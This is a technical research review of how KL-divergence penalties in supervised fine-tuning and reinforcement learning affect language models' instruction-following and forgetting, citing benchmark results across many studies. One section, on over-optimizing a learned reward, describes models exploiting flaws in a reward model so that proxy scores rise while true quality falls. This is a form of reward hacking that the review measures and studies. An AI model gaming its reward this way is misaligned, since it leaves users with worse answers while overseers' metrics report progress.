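The distance penalty raised all three models' MT-Bench scores, but only by 0.10 to 0.13 points. When Hao and colleagues repeated one of their other methods on Llama-3-8B with five random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.06. If that spread applies here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.085, so any one of these gains could be luck, though three gains in the same direction are more convincing. At the very least, the penalty didn't prevent these models from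 learning to follow instructions.

The way the researchers chose the penalty weight partly explains why their result differs from Shi and colleagues'. They tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.01 and compared them by their loss on 600 validation examples, which GPT-4 had written to resemble MT-Bench. They would have rejected any weight that stopped the model from learning, because its validation loss would have been high. They were therefore testing a penalty tuned for instruction-following, while Shi and colleagues' main comparison tested a heavy penalty with a fixed weight of 1. The tuning also gave the penalized models a small advantage, because ordinary SFT had only a learning rate to adjust.

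Closeness to the base may not be what helped during training. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the penalty that pulls the weights toward zero did better than the one that pulls them toward the base model. Either penalty can reduce overfitting to the training data.

The averaging results are better evidence for staying close to the base. Averaging moves the finished model part of the way back to its base, and it raised every score in the table. For the models trained with the distance penalty, the gains were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.24 points, and the last two are larger than the penalty's own effect. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have moved these models somewhat further from their bases than was best for instruction-following, which Hao and colleagues call overadaptation. They also found that MT-Bench scores for Llama-3-8B fell quickly when they trained for more epochs.

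They explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model, linear regression, in which a penalty keeps the new solution near the old one. Too little fine-tuning leaves an error because the model hasn't adapted to the new task, and too much leaves an error because it has fitted the noise in the data. In this model, the error on the new task falls as the penalty weight increases from zero to

λ = σ² / (nζ)

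where σ² is the amount of noise in the training data, n is the number of examples and ζ measures how much the new task differs from the old one. Beyond that point, the penalty prevents more useful learning than harmful overfitting, and the error rises again.

In the formula, the best penalty is stronger when the data is noisy and weaker when there are many examples or the model has a lot to change. A base model has to change a lot to start answering questions, so the analysis suggests a light penalty for it. The trend in Shi and colleagues' sweep agrees with this. However, a language model isn't a linear regression, and λ has a different meaning in the two settings.

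### Newer tests of KL penalties

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes SFT with a KL penalty as a comparison method, again with Llama-2-7B among the models. The researchers trained the models on medical data and tested them on three sets of questions. Llama-2-7B averaged 31.38 before fine-tuning, 33.37 after ordinary SFT and 30.95 after SFT with the KL penalty. The penalty removed the gain from fine-tuning, much as it did for Shi and colleagues at λ = 1.

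With the same method, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 65.27 before fine-tuning to 60.80 after SFT with the KL penalty, so a KL term in the loss doesn't guarantee that a model will retain its knowledge. These tests measure medical and general knowledge, and a model can score well on them without being able to write a letter or keep to a word limit.

There still seems to be no published test that starts from a base model, applies a KL penalty during SFT and reports IFEval. Some recent work comes close. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that IFEval accuracy rose from 0.398 to 0.504 after SFT with a KL penalty. The paper labels the starting model "Base", but it is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The result therefore shows that an instruct model can improve under a penalty, but not whether a base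 model could reach a similar score. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) sets up a test of the same trade-off, using IFEval to measure instruction-following and the knowledge test MMLU to measure unwanted drift. However, it limits drift by selecting training examples instead of applying a KL penalty.

IFEval could give a different result, especially at λ = 1. It uses a program to count words or look for a keyword instead of comparing the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, so it could detect a model that has learned a little. The untuned base model would also need to be scored, because ordinary text continuation can satisfy some of the checks by accident. Testing KL weights between 0.1 and 1 on the Dolly selection this way would answer most of what Shi and colleagues left open. Their hardware list suggests that this would take modest compute, with no more than four GPUs per run.

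## Does a KL penalty protect instruction-following that a model already has?

A KL penalty toward an instruct model can greatly reduce forgetting during further fine-tuning, and it probably protects instruction-following along with other abilities. The evidence on instruction-following is limited because the main experiment reports IFEval only within an average of six tests. Two studies found that models also forget much less when they train on their own responses, even without a KL penalty.

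### How much an instruct model can lose

Ordinary SFT can weaken instruction-following even when the new task has little to do with it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two instruct models on tool use, which means reading a software tool's documentation and writing a correct call to it. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the same models on 400 questions about recent news. They measured instruction-following with IFEval before and after fine-tuning.

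Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 53.3 on IFEval and fell to 40.3 after training on tool use and 43.4 after training on news. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 54.0 and fell to 46.1 and 47.8, respectively. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, and losses of 6 to 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

In the same four runs, scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by at most 2 points, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

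### A penalty combined with general text

Riemer and colleagues tested a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters on five tasks, one at a time: simplifying text, replying to someone in a given emotional state, guessing the question a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, and the researchers averaged the results over seven random seeds.

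They measured learning with BERTScore, which scores a response's similarity to a reference answer using a language model's internal representations. The models averaged about 81 before training. They measured forgetting as the drop in the mean of six tests: IFEval, MMLU, HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (commonsense).

Without any protection, the mean fell by 15.4 points. The largest model lost the most, dropping 20.9 points to 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's score of 48.1 before training. A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot. The product of its thin matrices changes every entry of the weight matrices they are attached to.

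It is less clear that larger models generally forget more. *RL's Razor* compared Qwen2.5 instruct models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at every size.

Riemer and colleagues' remedy combines the reverse KL penalty toward the starting model with approximate replay. Approximate replay mixes ordinary web text into the training data and trains the model to predict each next token, as in pre-training. True replay would reuse the model's original training data, but developers rarely publish it, so the researchers used an open collection of web pages instead.

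| Penalty weight | Web passages per task example | Mean loss on the six tests | Mean gain on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

At a weight of 0.01, the penalty alone removed 92% of the forgetting and kept 72% of the gain on the new tasks. At 0.1 it removed all of the forgetting but also most of the learning. Web text alone removed about two-thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced learning.

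Combining a very light penalty with one web passage per task example did better than either alone at preserving old abilities without giving up new ones. Using three passages per example helped a little more, but each passage takes about as much compute as a task example, so training uses roughly four times as much compute as it does with task examples alone. Using seven passages didn't help further.

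The lightest penalty slightly improved learning, from 2.5 to 2.7 on BERTScore. Riemer and colleagues suggest that a penalty discourages the model from relying on accidental features of a prompt, such as its exact phrasing. The 0.2 difference is too small to provide much evidence about that explanation.

Web text and the KL penalty may protect different abilities. Web text contains few instructions with matching answers, so it could help the model keep its knowledge and command of language but not its ability to obey a word limit. It might even encourage the model to continue a prompt instead of answering it. The penalty is a more direct safeguard for instruction-following because its reference is the instruct model itself. Testing this would require separate scores for the six tests, but the published results are averages.

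### What an average can hide

A higher average score can hide greater damage to instruction-following, as another of Zhu and colleagues' results shows. They compared SFT with SDFT, an earlier method in which the model learns from its own responses. After training on news, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged higher over five tests with SDFT than with SFT (59.7 against 57.4), but scored much lower on IFEval (35.1 against 43.4). SDFT's higher average came mainly from TruthfulQA, where it scored 53.9 against 36.8.

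Still, a large drop on one test is less likely when the average loss is close to zero. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, the 3B model lost an average of 0.1 points at a penalty weight of 0.01, or 0.6 points in total over the six tests. If IFEval had fallen by 10 points, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on news, the other five tests would have had to gain 9.4 points in total. That seems unlikely after training on headlines and short dialogues. The 14B model lost an average of 2.0 points at the same weight, or 12 points in total, so a large drop on IFEval is more plausible for that model.

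*RL's Razor* uses the same six tests and also reports their average. *Retaining by Doing* averages IFEval with four other tests when IFEval is not the new task. These averages all include instruction-following but don't measure it directly.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* reports a rise in an instruct model's IFEval accuracy. This is more direct evidence, but it doesn't measure how much loss the penalty prevented.

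### When the model has to learn new facts

A penalty has a different drawback when the new task requires knowledge that the model lacks. Zhu and colleagues' news questions are about events that happened after the models were trained, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered only 1.5% of them correctly at first. The researchers trained on reworded questions and answers and tested on the original wording, so a model couldn't answer correctly just by memorizing phrases. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy to 36.8%.

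They then added a forward KL penalty toward the starting model, which, as described earlier, substantially lowered accuracy at weights of 0.3 and above.

The penalty probably interfered with learning the news. The starting model assigns little probability to the name of someone who won an election it has never read about. Forward KL pulls the trained model back toward that prediction, just as it pulls the model back toward useful behavior such as respecting a word limit. Lower accuracy on the news questions therefore doesn't mean that the model became worse at following instructions.

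For these runs, Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy on the new task. They ran IFEval after ordinary SFT and two other methods, but give no IFEval scores for the models trained with the penalty. A weight of 0.3 might have kept the IFEval score near 53 or let it fall to 43. The comparison shows how much less new knowledge the model learns with the penalty, but not whether the penalty preserves instruction-following.

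The same nominal penalty weight also had very different effects in the two studies. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a weight of 0.1 made little difference in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but in Riemer and colleagues' it cut the gain on new tasks from 2.1 to 0.4. The direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues used forward KL, which had the larger effect at 0.1 in the two-outcome example.

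One possible cause is how the training program adds up the penalty. Zhu and colleagues average the KL divergence over the tokens of a response. If another program sums it over the tokens but averages the cross-entropy, the penalty on a 50-token response is effectively 50 times stronger. It's unclear from Riemer and colleagues' formula whether they summed or averaged. The studies also used different tasks, learning rates and ways of updating the model's weights, so a developer can't safely copy a penalty weight from either paper and has to try several.

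### A reference that has seen the answer

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), changes what the model stays close to. It starts with two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the correct response and a request to repeat it.

Both copies then read the correct response token by token. At each position, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the forward KL between them. Neither copy has to generate text, which saves time. After every step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the student's.

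The teacher usually gives the correct token a high probability because the answer is in its context. But it leaves some probability for reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the example has "weight", while ordinary SFT treats every alternative as wrong.

At positions in the tool-use data where the teacher's predictions were relatively uncertain, the starting model gave the example's token an average probability of 0.10. The teacher gave it 0.55, the model trained with GCD 0.86, and the model trained with SFT 0.94. GCD also left twice as much probability as SFT (0.10 against 0.05) on the five tokens that were most likely under the starting model.

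A KL penalty toward the starting model makes a new fact harder to learn, while the teacher in GCD supplies that fact. This helped the models learn the new task. On tool use, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 66.7% over five runs with GCD and 61.1% with SFT. GCD had a much weaker effect on instruction-following. The table gives IFEval scores, with accuracy on the new task in brackets.

| Model and new task | Before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
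|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool use | 53.3 (34.0) | 40.3 (60.8) | 41.2 (55.7) | 38.5 (66.3) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, news | 53.3 (1.5) | 43.4 (36.8) | 35.1 (10.3) | 44.5 (38.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tool use | 54.0 (52.6) | 46.1 (66.0) | 53.6 (35.1) | 47.8 (67.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | 54.0 (0.3) | 47.8 (48.3) | 50.1 (5.8) | 50.6 (45.8) |

GCD scored higher than SFT on IFEval in three of the four cases, but by only 1 to 3 points, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still lost 9 to 15 points. Keeping some probability on alternative wordings evidently isn't enough to preserve instruction-following. Zhu and colleagues call the gains in retention modest.

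### Training on the model's own responses

A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from its base during training. On-policy data, which the model generates itself, may cause less drift even without a penalty.

*RL's Razor* compared the two sources of text by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: maths, science questions and tool use. Some models learned by SFT from prepared responses, which for maths and science came from other, stronger models. Others learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each question and training favours those that score above their average. The reward depended only on whether the response was correct, and there was no KL penalty.

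The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at similar levels of success on the new task. With reinforcement learning, the average score on the six older tests hardly changed as the models improved. With SFT, the models forgot a substantial amount as they improved, especially in maths. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain their advantage here, although Riemer and colleagues cite this work as partly crediting KL regularization for that advantage.

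A small example shows why the source of the text matters. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in three ways, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and gives a wrong answer the other half of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, their probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The reverse KL from the starting model is then

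log(1/0.5) = 0.69

*RL's Razor* includes a proof that this is the smallest reverse KL possible for a model that is always right. SFT on examples that all use the third wording would also produce a model that is always right, but its reverse KL would be log(1/0.05), or 3.00, with the extra drift coming entirely from the choice of wording.

Under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward provably ends up at the always-right model closest to the starting one. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

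Further experiments suggest that the training text affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does. On the science questions, sampling responses from the model and training only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also used wrong answers, but took all its responses from sources other than the model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. When the researchers used SFT to train a fresh copy on responses from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, the copy matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if the training responses are close to what the model would have written.

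Some of the losses after SFT could still be a matter of format or style. Responses from another model may teach a way of reasoning that the trained model uses poorly, without removing the underlying ability. Besides benchmark scores, *RL's Razor* compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 would mean no change. SFT therefore changed more than the format of the answers, though a changed representation doesn't prove that the model lost an ability.

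Despite these findings, closeness to the starting model may still matter. *RL's Razor* argues that on-policy data works because it keeps the KL divergence small. The evidence for that link is weaker in language models, where the paper's experiments gave an R² of 0.71. The R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier comes from its tests on a small network that classified images of digits and clothing.

### Fresh responses and stale ones

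*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen instruct models, but disagrees about KL divergence, reporting that distance from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. The models were trained on three new tasks: IFEval itself, MMLU, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. SFT used responses from a larger Llama model. The "loss" columns below give the average drop on the other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests.

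| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

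The IFEval rows show how much a model improved at instruction-following after training for it, and SFT did better there. The MMLU and Countdown rows are more relevant to preserving instruction-following, since IFEval is one of the five tests used to calculate each loss. GRPO's average losses in those rows are close to zero.

The researchers also ran GRPO with a KL penalty (weight β = 0.05) and without one. Learning and forgetting were similar either way, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. The penalty therefore doesn't explain most of GRPO's advantage, but the exception is relevant here because IFEval tests instruction-following.

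On-policy data seems to prevent forgetting only if the model regenerates it during training. When the researchers used SFT on correct responses that the starting model had written before training, the models still forgot a great deal. When the model instead wrote new responses at the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU with little or no forgetting. The researchers tested this method only on the two Qwen models, but it takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which generates new responses at every step.

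The theory in *RL's Razor* doesn't easily explain why the older responses failed. Correct responses from the starting model are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should cause little drift. The most likely explanation is that SFT overfit to the particular samples. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, which fits that explanation, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task even after more epochs. A KL penalty might help here, since it would discourage overfitting to the samples without pushing the model away from the kind of response they contain.

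Riemer and colleagues tried replacing the web text in their recipe with text the model had generated, but found it too repetitive to make a meaningful difference. They used this text as general practice alongside the task data, whereas *Retaining by Doing* used the model's own responses to teach it the task.

### Where on-policy data falls short

A model can learn from its own correct responses only if it sometimes produces them. In SDFT, the student generates a response, and a teacher that is given the correct answer supplies the target probabilities at each token. When the student has no information about a news event, its response is usually wrong from the start, so the teacher has to supply probabilities for tokens that follow a wrong beginning. When Zhu and colleagues tested SDFT on news questions, it reached only 10.3% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 5.8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, far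 below SFT.

SDFT also did not reliably protect instruction-following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept most of its IFEval score, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score fell from 53.3 to 35.1 on the news task. It fell further than with SFT, even though the model learned much less. These scores come from Zhu and colleagues' version of SDFT, which uses forward KL because of a known problem in the released code. They tried several learning rates on the news task, and none improved accuracy much.

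On-policy data is therefore most promising when the model already has some ability at the new task, as with maths or tool use. To teach it facts it has never seen, developers have to use text it would not have written. In that case, they can reasonably add a light KL penalty and some general text, and run IFEval separately to check that the model still follows instructions.

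## What does a KL penalty do to instruction-following in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty can help or hinder instruction-following, depending largely on how well the reward captures what users want. A light penalty has improved people's ratings of the finished model when the reward came from a model of people's preferences. But in one recent experiment with a small model, where the reward came from a program that checked each instruction, a penalty strong enough to protect answer quality also removed nearly all of the gain on the checks.

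### The objective and its optimum

Supervised fine-tuning weighs the KL penalty against the probability of an example response, while reinforcement learning weighs it against a reward. Let p(y) be the trained model's probability of writing response y to an instruction, r(y) the reference model's, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J = Σ p(y) · R(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / r(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, this time over whole responses.

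Lambert derives the model that maximizes this objective. The first step is to define a new distribution,

p*(y) = r(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of r(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β · log[p*(y)/r(y)] + β · log Z. With this in place of R(y), the objective becomes

J = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore the reference model with every response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

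Suppose a response that complies with an instruction earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. The optimal policy's odds of compliance are then exp(1/β) times the reference model's. The table shows the result for two reference models, which comply 10% and 0.1% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Compliance, starting from 0.1 | Compliance, starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
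| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model complies only 23% of the time, even when the reference is the better one. In the similar example for supervised fine-tuning, the model still answered 48% of the time under reverse KL with λ = 1. The penalty reduces compliance more in reinforcement learning because the reward for complying is at most 1, while the cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning grows without limit as the example response becomes less likely.

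The penalty's effect depends only on the ratio of reward to β. If compliance earned 10 points instead of 1, a β of 1 would have the same effect as a β of 0.1 does in the table.

The formula also assumes that training finds the optimum, but a model can only learn from responses it writes. If it complies 10% of the time and writes eight responses to a prompt, there is a 57% chance that at least one complies. If it complies 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%, and it learns nothing from most prompts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared 13 training settings on small models, including two with a KL penalty (β = 1). In all 13, the number of successful groups of responses explained learning better than the number of problems or attempts did.

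Models that have been through SFT can usually produce a compliant response, though not on every attempt. *VerIF* (2025) gave two such models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, and the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response rose by over 20%. Reinforcement learning can make those responses more common without moving the model very far from its reference.

### InstructGPT and the weight of the penalty

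*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to optimal control theory in the 2000s, and its use in fine-tuning language models to Ziegler and colleagues' work in 2019. Researchers had by then already applied KL penalties to dialogue agents, an approach Jaques and colleagues helped develop.

The use of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning became well known through InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. The contractors then ranked the models' responses to other prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty at each token.

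The KL penalty kept the model close to the supervised model, not to GPT-3, so it preserved instruction-following that the model had already learned. It still left room for improvement, since contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more often.

This training also lowered some benchmark scores. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 64.3, the supervised model 57.7, and the model after reinforcement learning 43.7. A penalty toward the supervised model couldn't be expected to recover the drop from 64.3 to 57.7, because that model already had the lower score.

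Ouyang and colleagues therefore tried GPT-3 as the reference. Using their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, they raised β as high as 2.0, or 100 times its default. Scores on the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. They report similar results with the supervised model as the reference.

Mixing in pre-training text worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. This method adds a term to the objective that raises the probability the model gives to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. With enough weight on this term, the 1.3B model recovered its scores on both tests with little loss of reward. The largest model recovered only partly, reaching 59.9 on SQuADv2 compared with GPT-3's 64.3.

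One likely reason for the difference is that the penalty applied only to the model's responses to customers' prompts, while the pre-training text was much more varied. Riemer and colleagues' later results with web text are consistent with this explanation, though they found that the penalty and the text worked best together.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on instruction-following more directly by varying β and asking contractors to rate the responses, with pre-training text included in the training data. Ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Too large a penalty prevented useful learning, as the formula suggests, but the formula alone doesn't explain why removing the penalty also lowered the ratings. At β = 0, nothing in the penalty limits how far the model can change to increase its reward, even when the reward model is wrong.

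### Over-optimizing a learned reward

A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, mostly between ordinary responses. The language model may start to write unusual responses that the reward model overrates as training pushes it toward higher scores. The score then keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to avoid paying for huge numbers of ratings. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained language models using the proxies and scored the responses with the gold model.

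The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond that point, further drift makes the responses worse by the gold model's standard, even though the proxy score is still going up.

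A KL penalty limits drift, but Gao and colleagues found that it didn't raise the peak gold score. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the weight of the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training sooner would. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent versions, which may have already limited some of the drift that the penalty is meant to prevent.

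This is compatible with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues saw at β = 0. Of two runs of the same length, the one without a penalty drifts further and is more likely to pass the peak. Stopping that run earlier might have produced an equally good model. But a developer can't see the gold score during training, and a penalty is a convenient way to keep the model from drifting indefinitely.

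Later research extended the curve to direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't prevent it.

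However, the comparison with early stopping may be too simple. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests "reference resets", which periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, a reset has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β), so i rounds multiply them by exp(iR/β), which gives the optimum for a penalty of β/i toward the original reference. In the example above, two rounds at β = 1 would raise compliance from 0.1 to 0.45, the same as one round at β = 0.5.

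In the experiments, lowering β to β/i on this schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. The paper's explanation is that each new reference holds the model near the good responses it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty toward the original model doesn't. If that is right, the choice of reference affects how good the model becomes as well as when it stops changing.

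### How the KL term is estimated

No program can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so it has to estimate it from the responses the model writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common formulas. Let q be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the trained model's. The two estimators are

K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

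K1, the usual shortcut described earlier, gave 1.61 for an answer and −0.59 for a continuation. In the same example, K3 gives 0.81 and 0.21. Both average 0.51, the true reverse KL, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

An estimator of the KL divergence can be right on average and still push the model in the wrong direction, because training uses the estimator's gradient. The effect depends on whether the estimate is put in the reward or the loss. InstructGPT's training subtracted the estimate from the reward, so responses with a high estimate became less likely. GRPO popularized adding the estimate to the loss. In that case, the program differentiates the estimator's formula but leaves out how a change in the model also changes which responses it writes.

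K1 fails in the loss because its effects cancel on average, so it only adds noise. Suppose the trained model answers with probability 0.5. As that probability rises, K1 increases at a rate of 2 for responses that answer and decreases at a rate of 2 for those that don't. Each kind makes up half of the responses, so the average change is zero.

K3 in the loss does restrain the model from moving away from the reference, but its gradient is that of the forward KL, even though its average value is the reverse KL. The table shows the effect of this difference on a single choice between complying and not complying, calculated by setting the total gradient to zero. It again uses a reward of 1 and a reference model that complies 10% of the time.

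| β | Compliance, reverse KL (K1 in the reward) | Compliance, forward KL (K3 in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.1, someone who puts K3 in the loss believing that it penalizes reverse KL would expect almost perfect compliance, but the model would ignore the instruction 9% of the time. At higher weights, K3 in the loss restrains the model less than reverse KL does.

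Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with KL penalty weights (β) from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss made training unstable in many runs, and K3 in the reward made it collapse partly or completely at every weight. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on maths and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% on maths and 4% on science for Llama.

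Shah and colleagues attribute K1's higher scores to the correct gradient, but K1 may also have scored higher because it constrained the model less at these low weights. With both methods, scores fell as β rose, and K3 at half the weight did as well as K1. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen scored 0.455 with K3 at 0.05 and 0.450 with K1 at 0.1, while Llama scored 0.505 and 0.504 at the same settings. Comparing models that had drifted equally far from their base would show whether the correct gradient itself improves scores.

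These tests show that two training programs with the same β can constrain a model by different amounts, or not at all, which makes published values of β harder to compare. None of the tests measures instruction-following.

### Recipes that keep, shrink or drop the penalty

According to Lambert, most reinforcement learning from human feedback still uses KL penalties as of 2026. There is less agreement on whether to use them when a program scores the responses. A program that checks the answer to a maths problem doesn't become less accurate when the model writes something unusual, so one of the main reasons for the penalty is weaker.

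*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as an example of a common KL penalty weight in this kind of training. Recent experiments have often used smaller weights.

| Work | Source of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | model of people's preferences | 0.02 by default |
| Gao and colleagues | model of another model's preferences | 0 in most runs |
| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous training | correct answers to maths problems and puzzles | 0.005 |
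| Pyatkin and colleagues, base models | checks on instructions | 0 |

Gao and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to zero for base models without discussing why. One plausible reason is that penalizing a model for moving away from its base discourages instruction-following.

Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning the model learns from responses written by slightly older versions of itself. Shah and colleagues found that this kind of training was unstable without a KL penalty, but that a small penalty, with a weight of 0.005, kept it stable with either of the two reliable arrangements.

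Another option is to relax the penalty only where the model needs to explore. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) tests this on an arithmetic task by reducing the penalty on tokens the pre-trained model was uncertain about. This did slightly better than an ordinary penalty over a wide range of settings, although the margins of error were large. It could also help with instruction-following if a few early tokens determine whether a response complies, but the paper doesn't test that.

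*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues against removing the KL penalty entirely, because with β = 0 the objective doesn't refer to the base model, so the fine-tuned model can forget what the base model learned. In practice, the experiments on forgetting showed that on-policy data provides some protection by itself.

Other training settings can also cancel out a penalty. Many programs divide the reward signal by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. If 10% of responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the division makes the signal more than three times as strong relative to a fixed penalty. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a run that combined this division with a penalty of β = 1 needed about as many successful groups as a run with neither.

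### Training on checkable instructions

A small KL penalty may suit training on program-checked instructions less well than it seems to. The reward directly measures part of instruction-following, but the checks don't cover the rest of the request. This probably explains why Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised Tülu 3 8B's IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

They reduced this damage with a second reward instead of a KL penalty. A response that passed at least some of the checks gained a point if a reward model scored it highly and lost half a point if not. Training on the checks alone raised Tülu 3's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but cut its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 21.3%. Adding the second reward kept the win rate at 31.6%, but the IFEval score reached 86.1, less than half the gain from the checks alone.

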